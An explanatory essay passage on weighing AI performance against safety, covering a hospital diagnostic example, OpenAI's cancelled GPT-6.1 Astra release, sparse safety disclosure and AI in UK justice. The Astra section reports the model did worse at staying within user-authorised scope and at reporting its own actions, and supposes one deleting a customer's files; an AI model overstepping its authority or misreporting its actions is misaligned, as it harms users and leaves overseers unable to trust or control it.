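| The favoured principle has the stronger justification | Probably met, since a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary scan |
| The decision has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | Met only if patients come for the scan |
| No alternative is morally better | Doubtful, since the hospital could have collected more records from group B |
| The decision overrides the other principle as little as possible | Not met, since a miss rate of 20% in group B would have satisfied the hospital's five-point criterion |
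| The hospital minimises the bad effects | Depends on how quick and harmless the scan is |
| The hospital treats everyone affected impartially | Depends on whether it would ask group A to accept the same burden |

The exercise is useful here because the third and fourth conditions suggest changes the hospital had overlooked. But the conditions don't guarantee agreement, as Sanderson and colleagues concede. Developers who want the greatest total benefit might choose the model that finds the most patients overall, while others might choose the one that does most for the worst-off group. Both could fill in the table honestly. The paper reports no trial of the procedure, so it is unclear whether developers who follow it make better decisions or only document them better.

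### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and expected it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

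OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within the scope a user had authorised, and the other how the model reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This looks like a gate, since OpenAI decided against the model despite its better performance on complex tasks. But a company using a weighted sum would have made the same decision if it gave safety enough weight or thought the performance gain was small. To tell which rule OpenAI used, outsiders would need the scores and a threshold that it had fixed before testing.

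Jain's comparison suggests a third possibility, a rule that no model may be less safe than the one before it. Applied strictly, this rule would block many good models. If a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, it will still score worse on at least one of two tests about three times in four, by chance alone. The rule therefore needs a margin for chance and an absolute minimum level of safety, because a model can be safer than a dangerous predecessor and still be dangerous.

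The case also raises a problem for weighted sums, which assume that a point of safety counts the same however capable the model is. If a new model carries out ten times as many tasks without supervision and oversteps its authority at the same rate per task, it will cause ten times as many incidents. A more independent model therefore needs a higher safety score to keep the number of incidents constant.

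The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes cancel a planned release because of safety tests. But one cancelled launch can't show how often companies release models that did badly on internal tests, because companies have little reason to disclose those results.

### When one of the scores is missing

All five rules need a score for both qualities, and companies often publish only one. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported. The developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of general capability, but only five of 63 on nine tests of safety and other responsible AI qualities. Three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

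Developers test for safety internally, as Stanford HAI points out, but they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison. They have also become less open overall. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Suppose model A's developer publishes its performance score of 0.95 but no safety score. A customer who gives the two qualities equal weight should prefer A to B only if A's safety is above 0.75, but cannot know whether it is. Many customers would probably compare the two performance scores and choose A. A gate deals with this better if the customer treats a missing safety score as a failure, because the developer then has a reason to publish one.

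Stanford HAI also writes that there is no shared framework for measuring or comparing these trade-offs, which makes it hard to see whether developers are getting better at managing them. Sanderson and colleagues had published their procedure two years earlier, but it had not become a shared framework. If one company reports the accuracy it lost to a privacy safeguard and another reports the extra computing, nobody can tell which made the better trade-off, even if both followed a sensible procedure.

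Public services have a similar problem. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, commissioned Sargeant (2026) to review AI in the UK justice system. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, she identified 45 tools in use or development, for jobs such as transcribing hearings and giving legal advice. Only seven had a public evaluation. Another was undergoing a randomised trial, with results due in spring 2027. The remaining 37 had neither, though some may have been evaluated internally. Of the 45 tools, 27 were already live, and 22 of those had no public evaluation.

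Even the published research focuses more on performance than on the people affected. Of the 48 UK studies that Sargeant reviewed, 31 were mainly about the efficiency and effectiveness of the system, and six were mainly about what happened to the people using it. None examined the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. Human oversight is the main safeguard in policy, but no evaluation of a tool in use had examined whether it worked.

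Sargeant describes an Australian study by Mistica and colleagues (2021) of a tool that directs requests for free legal help to the right lawyers. The tool's overall F1 score was 0.671, but its score for older people was 0.540. A charity that saw only the overall score might reasonably adopt the tool without realising that it would serve older clients much worse than others.

The benefits can also be smaller than expected. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, a summary of a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, states that AI for summarising and drafting did not make police work more efficient. If that is true of a particular tool, the force has no performance gain to weigh against the risks and can reject the tool without a decision rule.

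### Who should choose

People who gain from performance and don't bear the harm are likely to give performance too much weight, even if they mean well. OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and would have earned the revenue from a release, but if the model had exceeded its authority and deleted a customer's files, the customer would have suffered most of the damage. At the hospital, a director can likewise set the threshold for group B without ever receiving a false alarm.

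Experts understand the scores, which is the best argument for leaving the choice to them. They know that a difference of 0.01 may be chance, and may see that more data would remove the conflict. But they can know how to measure a risk without knowing how much of it other people should bear. Sanderson and colleagues warn that without an organisational policy, the outcome can depend on the preferences and biases of individual developers.

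JUSTICE proposes an independent body to set standards for police AI that includes a citizens' panel or assembly. The panel could raise concerns that performance tests leave out. Sargeant found that people judge AI in the justice system largely by whether the process treats them fairly and with dignity, which few evaluations measure.

The way a panel combines its members' views can change its decision. Suppose three members give performance weights of 50%, 50% and 95%. The first two prefer model B and the third prefers A. If they vote, B wins by two to one. If they average their weights, performance gets 65% and A wins, because one member with an extreme view has outweighed the other two. But voting can let a majority impose a risk on a small group that objects strongly. Members also need to know what the scores mean for people. They can judge "three in ten dangerous requests get a harmful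 answer", but probably not a safety score of 0.70.

Unlike experts and panels, the law can bind companies that would rather not take part. It also protects a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. But legislators act slowly and can't foresee every use of a model, and a threshold that suits a spam filter would be far too lax for a hospital. JUSTICE proposes that the standards body write statutory codes of practice, which it expects to be more agile, and cites the regulator for forensic science as a precedent.

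These arguments support giving each group a different part of the decision. Experts are best placed to measure the options and draw the frontier. The law should set the gates for severe harm, especially harm to people who never chose to use the system, because better performance shouldn't excuse a company from meeting them. Among the options that pass the gates, the people who would get the false alarms and the diagnoses have the strongest claim to decide how many false alarms an earlier diagnosis is worth. At the hospital, that means asking patients in group B before changing their threshold, and again once they have lived with the result.
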